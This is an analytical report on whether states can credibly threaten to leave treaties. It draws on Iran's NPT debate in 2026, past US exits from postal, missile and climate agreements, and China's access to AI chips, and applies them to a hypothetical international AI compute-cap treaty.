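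Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. A month later the lawmaker Malek Shariati announced a bill with "triple-urgency" status, which is meant to speed it through parliament. The Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reported that the bill would take Iran out of the NPT, repeal the law that put the 2015 nuclear deal into effect and endorse new partnerships with friendly states for peaceful nuclear technology. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman for parliament's national security committee, said the treaty had "brought us no benefit" and had not protected Iran from attack. He also said Iran still had no intention of building nuclear weapons. Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026) noted that parliament had not met since the bombing began and that nobody knew when it would.

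In September, Iranian lawmakers again demanded withdrawal from the treaty. On 9 September the IAEA's board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. On 19 September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, called withdrawal a possible response to American and Israeli threats. The next day the lawmaker Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani told parliament that he and others had submitted another triple-urgency exit bill. The speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve the bill before parliament could debate it, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*.

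Мамаев (2026) reports in *Иран пока не решил, выходить ли из Договора о нераспространении ядерного оружия* that Iran threatened in late October to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if American strikes resumed. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the body of clerics that chooses the supreme leader, called on the authorities to discuss withdrawal. Three days later a senior lawmaker described leaving as a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026).

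Iran had not left the treaty as of early December 2026. TASS's *Iran has yet to communicate its decision regarding NPT membership to MFA* quoted the foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, as saying on 23 November that the ministry had received no decision to withdraw and that Iran remained a party. Fakti.bg's *Iran Has Not Decided to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* reported no sign a day later that Iran had sent a formal notice. Even if Iran had sent one that week, the three-month notice period would have run until late February 2027. Iran also has no suspended notice from an earlier year that would let it copy North Korea's one-day exit.

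### What Iran makes and what it buys

Iran now builds its own centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA estimates that before the strikes of June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent. With further enrichment, that stock would be enough for ten weapons, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms are still at one site, which would be enough for four weapons at roughly 44 kilograms each.

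Iran's main nuclear import is fuel for its power station at Bushehr, which Russia built and supplies. Losing that fuel would reduce Iran's electricity supply but would not slow a weapons programme based on enriched uranium. A supplier's cut-off would likewise have hurt North Korea without slowing its weapons programme. The March bill's call for new nuclear partnerships suggests that its sponsors nevertheless wanted to replace whatever help Iran might lose by leaving. Russia is the most obvious partner, but Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Moscow had no interest in seeing Iran leave the NPT, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Багаи*.

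Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, a setback that suppliers had been unable to impose. Iran's remaining uranium is of limited use for weapons until it can be enriched further, so Iran now has less to gain from leaving the treaty than it had in early June 2025. If Iran tried to rebuild the plants after announcing an exit, Israel and the United States would have strong reason to look for them.

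### Why Iran has threatened so often and stayed

Some of the apparent threats came from people who could not carry them out. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said in November that lawmakers had registered exit bills and would pass one urgently once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to Vesti.bg's *Иранският парламент е готов спешно да приеме закон за излизане от ДНЯО*. The bills of March and September show that some lawmakers want to leave the treaty, or want foreigners to think so, but they are weak evidence of the leadership's intentions. The threat to leave if strikes resume deserves more weight because it came from Mohsen Rezaei, who holds a senior security post, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026). That threat was conditional, so if Iran stays in the treaty while there are no new strikes, that does not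 show Rezaei was bluffing.

Iran also already has much of what it would gain by leaving. Inspectors have had no access to the bombed enrichment plants since June 2025, and Iran has not accounted for its enriched uranium. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reports that Iran wants to make access part of a wider settlement to end the war. Formal withdrawal would add the legal freedom to build a weapon, which Iranian officials say they don't want, and would give up a threat that Iran can still bargain with. This would explain why Iran stays in the treaty even if it did not fear attack, but only while other states tolerate a member that keeps inspectors out. The September vote suggests that their patience is limited.

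Diplomatic protection from Russia and China gives Iran another reason to stay in the treaty. Both voted against the September resolution and can veto new measures in the Security Council. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) reported that Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group expected them to ensure that Western pressure "hits a wall" there. An exit that Russia opposes might weaken that support, although China kept shielding North Korea after 2003. Asked whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear doctrine, Baghaei said that Tehran consulted both but made its own decisions.

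The greatest drawback of leaving is probably the risk of further attack. Israel and the United States have bombed Iran's nuclear sites in two successive years, and both would see an announcement that Iran was leaving as the start of a rush to build a weapon. Iranian lawmakers argue for leaving on the grounds that Iran was a member both times and membership did not keep it safe. But as with a supply cut-off, the risk of attack can deter an exit only to the extent that leaving would increase it.

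The invented numbers from the first section can be extended to illustrate this. A state that bought little abroad would gain 10 outside the treaty and lose 7, counting both the benefits of membership and the other losses from leaving, so it would leave. Suppose that an attack would mean a further loss of 20, and that leaving raises the chance of one from 0.3 to 0.6. This adds 0.3 × 20 = 6 to the expected losses from leaving, bringing them to 13, so the state stays. But if leaving raises the chance of attack only from 0.9 to 1, it adds just 2, and the state still leaves because the total of 9 is less than the gain of 10.

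Mohsen Rezaei's condition fits this reasoning, because new strikes would show that staying had not kept Iran safe. Iran also stayed in the treaty in March 2026, which fits less well, because the bombing was already under way and leaving could hardly have made an attack more likely. Parliament was not meeting, and the leadership may have feared that an exit would prolong the war or bring in more countries. Fear of attack may also have mattered less than the advantages of staying in without admitting inspectors. The lull since then has not settled the question. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported on 13 November that the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment, but that the debate in Iran was intense.

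Fear of attack may be keeping Iran in the NPT. Iranian officials have not said so, and they would have little reason to admit it, but it can be inferred from Iran's position. Iran makes the key nuclear material itself, so suppliers cannot take it away. Sanctions and a naval blockade are already in place, so the threat of economic punishment adds less. Force is the main form of pressure that Israel and the United States can still increase.

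North Korea and Iran could both consider leaving the nuclear treaty because they had their own route to a bomb. North Korea left when it had China's protection and could shell Seoul if attacked. Iran has missiles and can disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, but these did not prevent two rounds of bombing. This difference in their ability to deter an attack is the best available explanation for why only North Korea has left, though Iran may still leave. If a state could make its own AI chips, suppliers would find it just as hard to keep that state in an AI treaty, and the threat of force would be the main deterrent to leaving.

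## The United States and its record of leaving treaties

The United States has left major arms control treaties without much fear of attack or of losing supplies. It has also threatened to leave agreements to get better terms, and stayed once it got them. Other members can persuade a state that wants better terms to stay, but if the state wants to do what the treaty forbids, it will stay only if they allow it.

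### Threats to win better terms

The Universal Postal Union sets the rates that national postal services pay each other for delivering foreign mail. Under a system dating from 1969, developing countries, including China, paid less than rich ones. Peter Navarro, a trade adviser to President Trump, estimated that this cost the US Postal Service about $500 million a year, mainly for small packages from China.

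According to the Universal Postal Union's *US officially revokes intent to withdraw from postal union* (2019), the union received an American letter of withdrawal on 17 October 2018, after talks on new rates failed. The withdrawal would have taken effect a year later. The administration said it would take the letter back if further negotiations succeeded.

The members met in Geneva in September 2019, with less than a month of the notice period left. They voted 78 to 57 against letting every country set its own rates immediately. The next day they unanimously agreed to phase in self-set rates. Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter mail a year, including the United States, could start in July 2020. The Universal Postal Union's *Factsheet* (2019) says the deal also capped annual increases, to protect customers from sudden price jumps. The United States then revoked its notice.

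The threat gave the United States leverage because it was a founding member that received a lot of the world's mail, and because the concession was easy for other members to make. Fifty-seven countries had already voted for a more radical change, and other large importers could use the new rates too. Even China supported the compromise. One of its postal officials expected delivery charges to almost triple, but China would also earn more for delivering foreign mail.

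Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018 as well. The other members then moved faster on a 2014 promise to spend 2 per cent of national income on defence, as von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recount. The effect of this threat is harder to judge because Trump never sent formal notice, and the allies had already promised the money and were worried about Russia.

### Treaties that Washington wanted to end

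The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range missiles. Its negotiators reasoned that if one side built such a defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. President George W. Bush wanted such defences, and on 13 December 2001 he gave the six months' notice the treaty required.

Like the NPT, the ABM Treaty required a departing state to cite "extraordinary events". The American notice, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, cited other states' missile programmes and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty, so Russia could have kept the United States in only by letting it build missile defences.

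Russia had repeatedly criticised the idea of an American exit from the ABM Treaty but reacted mildly when it came. Russia wanted better relations with the United States, and its defence minister described the American missile defences as "virtual". The day after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, Russia said that it would no longer observe START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, calls this step largely symbolic, since START II had never entered into force and the two countries had signed another arms treaty three weeks earlier.

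Bush also left without a vote in Congress. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued to stop him, arguing that a president could not end a treaty alone. The Supreme Court had dismissed a similar case in 1979, over a defence treaty with Taiwan, without settling the question. A president who can leave without a vote can threaten to leave more believably, but this also means other countries cannot be sure that the next president will honour an American promise to stay.

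The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States concluded that Russia had developed a cruise missile that broke the ban. Trump said in October 2018 that he would end the treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined and had deployed thousands of missiles within that range.

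In December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance with the INF Treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) cites press reports that the administration had planned to send its withdrawal notice on the day of his announcement, but waited because German Chancellor Angela Merkel and other European leaders wanted more time for talks. In January Russia reportedly offered to display the disputed missile if the United States would show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. American officials refused, saying that an inspection could not establish how far the missile could fly and that Russia had to destroy it. The United States gave notice on 2 February 2019 and left six months later.

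Russia had good reason to believe the threat but still offered no concession that Washington would accept. By the American account, Russia already had the forbidden missile, so the treaty's end would do it little harm and would let it build more of them openly. In the terms used earlier, p was close to 1 but L was small. Russia also had no way to resolve Trump's complaint about China.

After leaving the INF Treaty, the United States needed time to field the missiles it had banned. The Pentagon planned to test a cruise missile within weeks and thought it might deploy it 18 months later, but expected a new ballistic missile to take at least five years. No country had yet offered to host either weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdraws from INF Treaty; Missile Tests to Begin This Month* (2019). Leaving a treaty that caps compute could bring results much sooner. A developer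 with a large data centre could begin training a bigger model as soon as the exit took effect, unless the treaty had already made the developer give up its chips.

### Sixty-six bodies in one order

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 35 outside the United Nations and 31 within it, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). The order was less drastic than the total makes it look, because few of the bodies were formal intergovernmental organisations. The United States belongs to about 90 of these, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found only a handful on the list, such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Many of the other bodies are forums, coalitions and funds. The list also includes the United Nations University, which has no member states, so the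 United States had no membership to end.

The order defines withdrawal from UN bodies as ceasing to participate in or fund them, as far as the law allows. The full text, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026), also covers two groups concerned with digital policy, the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise. The Universal Postal Union is not on the list, so the 2019 bargain seems to have lasted.

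The most consequential exit on the list is from the 1992 UN climate convention, which the Senate ratified unanimously. The Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) calls this a bigger step than leaving the 2015 Paris Agreement, which sets out countries' pledges to cut emissions. Presidents Obama and Biden used the convention to justify joining Paris without a new Senate vote, so leaving it may make a return to Paris harder. The exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

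Trump's order named no reforms that would keep the United States in any of the bodies. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, wasteful or a threat to American sovereignty. Some of the exits may never happen, since the United States could reverse its decisions during the waiting periods. But the withdrawals have continued. On 28 September 2026 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, the Associated Press reported.

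The order is weaker evidence about an AI treaty than its length suggests. Trump kept the United States in the United Nations, where it has a veto on the Security Council, and in the World Bank, where it has the largest share of votes. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas note that he mostly chose to leave smaller bodies in which the United States had less influence. The United States would probably insist on a lot of influence over any AI treaty it joined, which would make the treaty more like the institutions it has stayed in.

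### What leaving costs

A state that leaves a treaty can expect fewer agreements with its former partners. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt estimates this loss using data on multilateral treaties registered with the United Nations between 1945 and 2010. He looked at 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty that the others kept. For each, he compared how often the remaining members and states outside the treaty ratified agreements with the departing state before and after it left.

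In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it. States outside the treaty did not react in the same way. Schmidt concludes that breaking a commitment damages a state's relations with its treaty partners more than its general reputation.

The fall was larger after exits that attracted much attention. Leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects, whereas leaving a human rights or environmental treaty did not. An AI treaty would be prominent and concern security, so 7.9 per cent might be too low. But that figure is an average for all kinds of states, and few governments can easily do without agreements with the United States. A quarrel among the members could have caused both the exit and part of the later fall, although Schmidt's comparison with outsiders rules out some other explanations.

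His estimate applies only if the other members keep the treaty going. An AI treaty between the United States and China alone would end when either left, as the INF Treaty did. Even under a wider treaty, the loss of agreements would add only a little to P, the punishments for leaving other than a supply cut-off. A government that thought AI would determine which country was most powerful would probably accept 8 per cent fewer agreements for seven years.

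The loss to the remaining members is harder to judge. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations and found that withdrawals do not generally end them. Exits by economically powerful states were even associated with survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state came back. The United States, for example, left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

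Other countries would still have reason to take an American threat to leave an AI treaty seriously. When an organisation survives by adopting the reforms that the departing state wanted, that state has got its way by leaving. The United States would also probably be a founding member, and losing a founding member is more dangerous to an organisation. Other countries might follow it out. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left within five years.

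An organisation can also survive without achieving its purpose. A compute cap would achieve little without American developers, whereas the World Health Organization can still coordinate the response to an epidemic after the American exit, though with less money.

### What the United States could do alone

American companies design most AI chips and run the largest cloud services, so if the United States left a treaty, its developers would already have plenty of computing power at home. Chinese developers have much less. In The Week's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI dangers?*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading Chinese firms, have "limited access to AI computing power". The United States could also withhold chips and cloud services from countries that tried to punish it for leaving.

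The United States cannot make advanced AI chips alone. It relies on Taiwanese factories, Dutch EUV machines and mostly South Korean memory. China also refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic components.

These gaps would weaken an American threat only if a supplier was likely to exploit them. China would have the clearest motive, since an American exit would threaten it directly, and it already controls exports of rare earths. The other suppliers are American partners that rely on Washington, so q is probably lower for them. The chips already in American data centres would also give Washington time to find other suppliers, though it would eventually need new chips.

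Local opposition to data centres could limit what American developers would gain if the United States left the treaty. The Brussels Times' *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* reports that local opponents blocked or delayed about 75 data centre projects, worth $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Lifting a compute cap would not help a company that could not get permission to build or enough electricity.

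### If leaving frees China too

An American exit might also free China from the limits on its own models. The value of freedom outside the treaty, W, would then be lower because the United States would have to compete with an unrestricted China, and the value of staying, S, would include China's restraint.

Suppose that training models without limits is worth 10 to the United States if China stays under the cap, but only 6 if China starts racing. Let S be 4, other punishments 2 and the expected loss from supply cut-offs 1, so that exit must be worth more than 7. The United States would leave if China kept to the cap, but if China would respond by racing, the United States would stay and its threat to leave would be a bluff. Suppose instead that American officials believe China is cheating, so that S falls to 2. Exit then only has to be worth more than 5, so the threat is credible even if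 China would race, because exit would still be worth 6.

The United States left the ABM and INF missile treaties when it placed little value on the other side's restraint. When Bush announced the ABM withdrawal in 2001, he said the old hostility with Moscow no longer existed, and he did not expect Russia to start an arms race in response. In 2019 American officials thought Russia was already violating the INF Treaty, which had never limited China. Leaving the INF Treaty still had drawbacks. President Putin suspended Russia's participation and said Russia would develop new missiles, but would deploy them in Europe or Asia only after the United States had done so. China warned of countermeasures if American missiles came to Asia.

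China's restraint on AI could be worth much more to Washington. The Brussels Times column argues that a slowdown binding both countries would freeze the race while the United States was still ahead, which would give Washington a reason to keep a treaty and Beijing a reason to refuse one. The column also says that China is catching up, citing OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models. American models' share of the text processed there fell from around 70 per cent to nearer 30 per cent in a year. This is weak evidence about the most capable models, because cheap Chinese models account for much of the change and American firms still dominate the expensive end of the market. But if the gap is closing, an American exit would free a competitor that was gaining ground.

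An American government confident of its lead might prefer an open race that it expected to win over a treaty. It might also leave because it could not tell whether China was complying. An official who thought, as David Sacks does, that nobody could verify Chinese promises would put little value on them, so his threat to leave would be credible. Reliable inspections in China would make American exit threats less credible, because Washington would know what it would lose by leaving.

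### If Washington fears uncontrolled AI

A government might join an AI treaty because it feared that developers would lose control of their systems. If it later threatened to leave, other members could reasonably doubt that it would, since leaving would bring back that danger and the government's fear of it would lower W.

The government that threatens to leave a treaty may not be the one that signed it. Obama took the United States into the Paris Agreement, Trump took it out, Biden rejoined, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect on 27 January 2026. A president worried about AI could likewise sign a treaty, and a less worried successor could leave it.

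Fear of AI can also be a reason to leave a treaty. An American president might think that AI would be dangerous if China controlled it but manageable if the United States did, and conclude that the United States had to develop it first. Trump reasoned similarly about missiles in August 2019, when he told reporters that if Russia would not keep its commitments, "we always have to be in the lead".

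Trump's statements about AI in 2026 also emphasized leading. He has said repeatedly that the country that leads in AI "wins", and that regulating the technology would help China. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, called for international cooperation at the United Nations. Trump rejected it in his own speech there, according to the Indian Express column *US and China are unlikely to limit the development*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more open to contact with Beijing and has called for "more transparency" between the two countries. But he has also said that the United States needs more open-source models, which anyone can use and adapt, to counter China's.

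These statements suggest that the present administration values its own freedom from limits more than it values restraint by China. They are weak evidence for how it would behave inside a treaty, because a government that held these views would be unlikely to sign a cap. A later administration that signed one would presumably see the risks differently, but other members would still have to consider that the next election could bring in a president who agreed with Trump.

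A threat from such a president could be a demand for better terms, as in the postal dispute, or the first step towards leaving, as with the missile treaties. Members could bargain over many parts of an AI treaty, including the level of the compute cap, exemptions for military research and the scope of inspections. They might be able to keep Washington in by agreeing to a higher cap, but if it wanted no cap at all, they would have to give up the treaty's main purpose to keep it in.

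The other members would also have to consider how long a concession would keep the United States in. The postal deal let Washington set its own rates from 2020, which left it little to complain about. But developers held back by a compute cap would probably want it raised again as their methods improved, and each new president could renew the threat to leave.

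## China without foreign chips and lithography

If an AI treaty collapsed, American developers would still have access to most of the world's AI chips. Chinese developers would have far fewer, and China's chip industry cannot yet replace imports. They also rent computing power in foreign data centres, but the US government has begun to block that access. China could respond by withholding minerals that American industry needs, as it did in 2025.

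### The chips China already has

Analysts measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (a 2022 model) needed to do as many calculations per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling. It estimates that five American companies owned 71 per cent.

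The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that these amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3 per cent of the world total. Adding the median to the legal stock raises China's share of the world total to roughly 8 per cent, or 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the median as about a third of China's compute. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's compute.

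Other estimates are higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached about 2.7 million by adding up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western cloud services. A second ChinaTalk writer worked backwards from the computing jobs that Chinese companies run and got 2.8 million, but admitted to a lot of guesswork and warned that both numbers could be wrong. Rented compute probably explains part of the difference from Epoch's figures.

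### Licensed chips that Beijing kept out

American policy on selling chips to China has changed direction several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet export limits, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese companies buy the stronger H200. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States, a 25 per cent tariff and a cap of half the quantity sold to American customers.

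The Commerce Department then approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

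Few of the chips reached the mainland. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). China approved the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but some 600,000 were still in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them in.

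Nvidia said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation chips to China, and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in its third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

The H200 does about as many calculations per second as the H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would increase the stock of 1.8 million by a third. Beijing has held them back because it wants Chinese companies to buy domestic processors, but those companies are short of compute. A server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in late October, three times the price a year earlier, according to Sen in *China's Nvidia H200 Bottleneck Deepens*. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million weaker Nvidia cards, worth over $35 billion, that American rules still allow.

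The United States can do little to keep China in a treaty by offering chips while Beijing blocks their import. Beijing might accept them on better terms, or once domestic supply looked secure. For now it is forgoing a large amount of compute to depend less on the United States, as a government would if it wanted to be able to defy American pressure later.

### Compute rented abroad

Chinese companies can also rent chips in foreign data centres. American rules left this largely uncontrolled until November 2026. The Commerce Department had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because no hardware, software or technology went to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

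Nobody has a good figure for how much compute China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies worldwide offered about 9 million H100-equivalents for rent, several times China's own stock, but that figure covers the whole market, not just China's share.

The rule of 16 November requires an American licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the limit applies to the combined total for linked data centres and can cover chips already installed if their use changes. The limit is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is enough for a Chinese start-up to run a product, but too little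 for a leading developer to train a large model.

It is uncertain how strictly Washington will apply the rule. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge licence applications case by case, so the rule is not an outright ban. WilmerHale questions whether the Commerce Department has the legal authority for it. The firm also sees signs of a split within the government, because the department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed it. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. On 23 November Washington also blacklisted an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount*.

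### What China can make for itself

Huawei makes China's leading AI chips. David Feith, who supports export controls, writes for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. He cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, between 1 and 2 per cent of the 6.89 million estimated for the United States. A B300 is roughly as powerful as two and a half H100s, so Huawei's 2026 output would equal at most 400,000 H100s, fewer than the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

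Epoch AI's figures also suggest a wide gap. By its account, a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. It also says that in 2024 China legally received about a million Nvidia chips, most of them weakened versions, while Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its main AI chip.

Lithography limits the quality of Chinese chips. China cannot buy extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so its factories use older deep-ultraviolet ones and must expose the finest patterns several times, which is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

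Memory may limit how many advanced AI chips China can make. Sen reports that American restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment are holding back production. Huawei's output over the next few years therefore depends heavily on how quickly Chinese memory makers can expand.

### What a cut-off would stop, and when

A complete cut-off would hurt China in stages.

| Supply | Position in late 2026 | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
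|---|---|---|
| Compute rented abroad | American licence needed above about 750 H100s | Within days |
| New Nvidia chips | H200 shipments stopped; weaker cards on order | Growth slows at once; installed chips keep running |
| High-bandwidth memory | Already restricted | Within months, as stockpiles run out |
| Chipmaking machines, parts and repairs | No EUV; older machines in use | Over several years |

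Rented compute is the only item China could lose almost entirely in a week. Chips on the mainland would soon make up a smaller share of the world's compute, even while they still worked. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, if China started a year with 9 per cent of the total and added nothing, it would finish with 3 per cent.

The United States already restricts most of what the table lists, so the additional threat it could attach to an exit is mainly to cut off the weaker Nvidia cards, parts for existing factories, and whatever foreign cloud capacity the new rule leaves open. That would still be a substantial loss for companies that are paying triple for servers.

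### How far behind its models are

Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's index of model capability. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes an American lead of four to eight months in its scenarios.

Leaders of Chinese laboratories have complained that they lack compute. Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that some of them thought they might never catch up. Their companies also have far less money than their American rivals. But they can narrow the gap without more chips by learning from American models. In April the White House accused Chinese actors of copying American systems on an industrial scale by training their own models on those systems' answers, though it did not say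 that Beijing had endorsed the copying.

A lag of several months behind the United States limits what China could gain by leaving a treaty, because China would resume the race from behind. The lag would matter less if China could catch up before the United States restarted its own development.

### Rare earths as counter-leverage

China refines 91 per cent of the world's magnet rare earths, according to International Energy Agency figures in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). It produces 99 per cent of raw gallium and about 80 per cent of natural graphite, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in chips, weapons, batteries and motors.

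Beijing first used this position against the United States in December 2024, when it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony in response to new American chip controls. It restricted exports of seven rare earths in April 2025, after Trump announced worldwide tariffs, and sharply widened those controls in October (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*).

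At the end of that month, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce. According to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025), Washington rolled back an expansion of its restrictions on Chinese companies, dropped a planned 100 per cent tariff, cut another from 20 to 10 per cent and extended a pause on others for a year. China suspended its October controls and promised to buy American soybeans.

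China kept its April controls as leverage, according to Semafor's *Trump-Xi trade deal brings rare earths reprieve* (2025), although the White House had said that China would also issue general licences that effectively removed them. China's licensing requirements were still in place a year later.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments extended their truce by two months, Outlook India's *US-China Trade Truce Extended* reported. On 9 November China formally extended its pause on the October rare-earth controls to 10 January 2027. Later that month it extended its suspension of the export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January. Exports to the American military remain forbidden, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). The day after the second extension, the United States announced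 plans for a new 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

Mineral controls make it riskier for the United States to cut China off, which lowers q. The American concessions at Busan are good evidence for this, because one of them concerned export restrictions and not just tariffs. Weeks later, Trump decided to allow H200 sales, although Nvidia had also lobbied hard for this.

Events in November 2026 show the limits of this leverage. Washington tightened its chip rules days before a summit, knowing that China could restore its mineral controls. China said the new rules violated what the two leaders had agreed and warned of countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban. It may be waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rules. The Straits Times' *China warns Nvidia’s Jensen Huang comeback doesn’t end ‘malicious’ risks from US* says strict enforcement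 could cut off a major source of the computing power that Chinese developers need. If the rules took effect on 19 November as scheduled, the 90-day period for existing data centres ends in mid-February, after both mineral suspensions run out. Beijing will have to decide on the next extension before it knows how strict enforcement will be.

China's leverage from minerals will also shrink as the United States finds other suppliers, though Semafor expected that to take years. In a treaty dispute in the next few years, China could probably make a cut-off damaging enough to the United States that Washington would hesitate.

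### A pause that becomes harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models an agreement between a leader and a follower to pause the development of the most capable AI. Its setting comes from Plan A, an AI Futures Project proposal in which the United States and China pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. Gan stresses that his numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate either country's abilities.

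In the model, AI capability runs from systems that automate machine-learning engineering to systems that surpass human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader covers this distance in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but research speed doubles only once a year, because four times the compute makes research twice as fast. The follower starts six months behind. It advances through its own research and through diffusion, the adoption of methods the leader has already developed.

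If the leader stops, the follower needs longer than six months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. Let u be the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment the leader stops. With research at a constant speed,

catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

If u is 3.9, the ratio is 2, so a six-month lead gives the leader 12 months. The full model, in which research speeds up, also uses 12 months, with diffusion initially supplying 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

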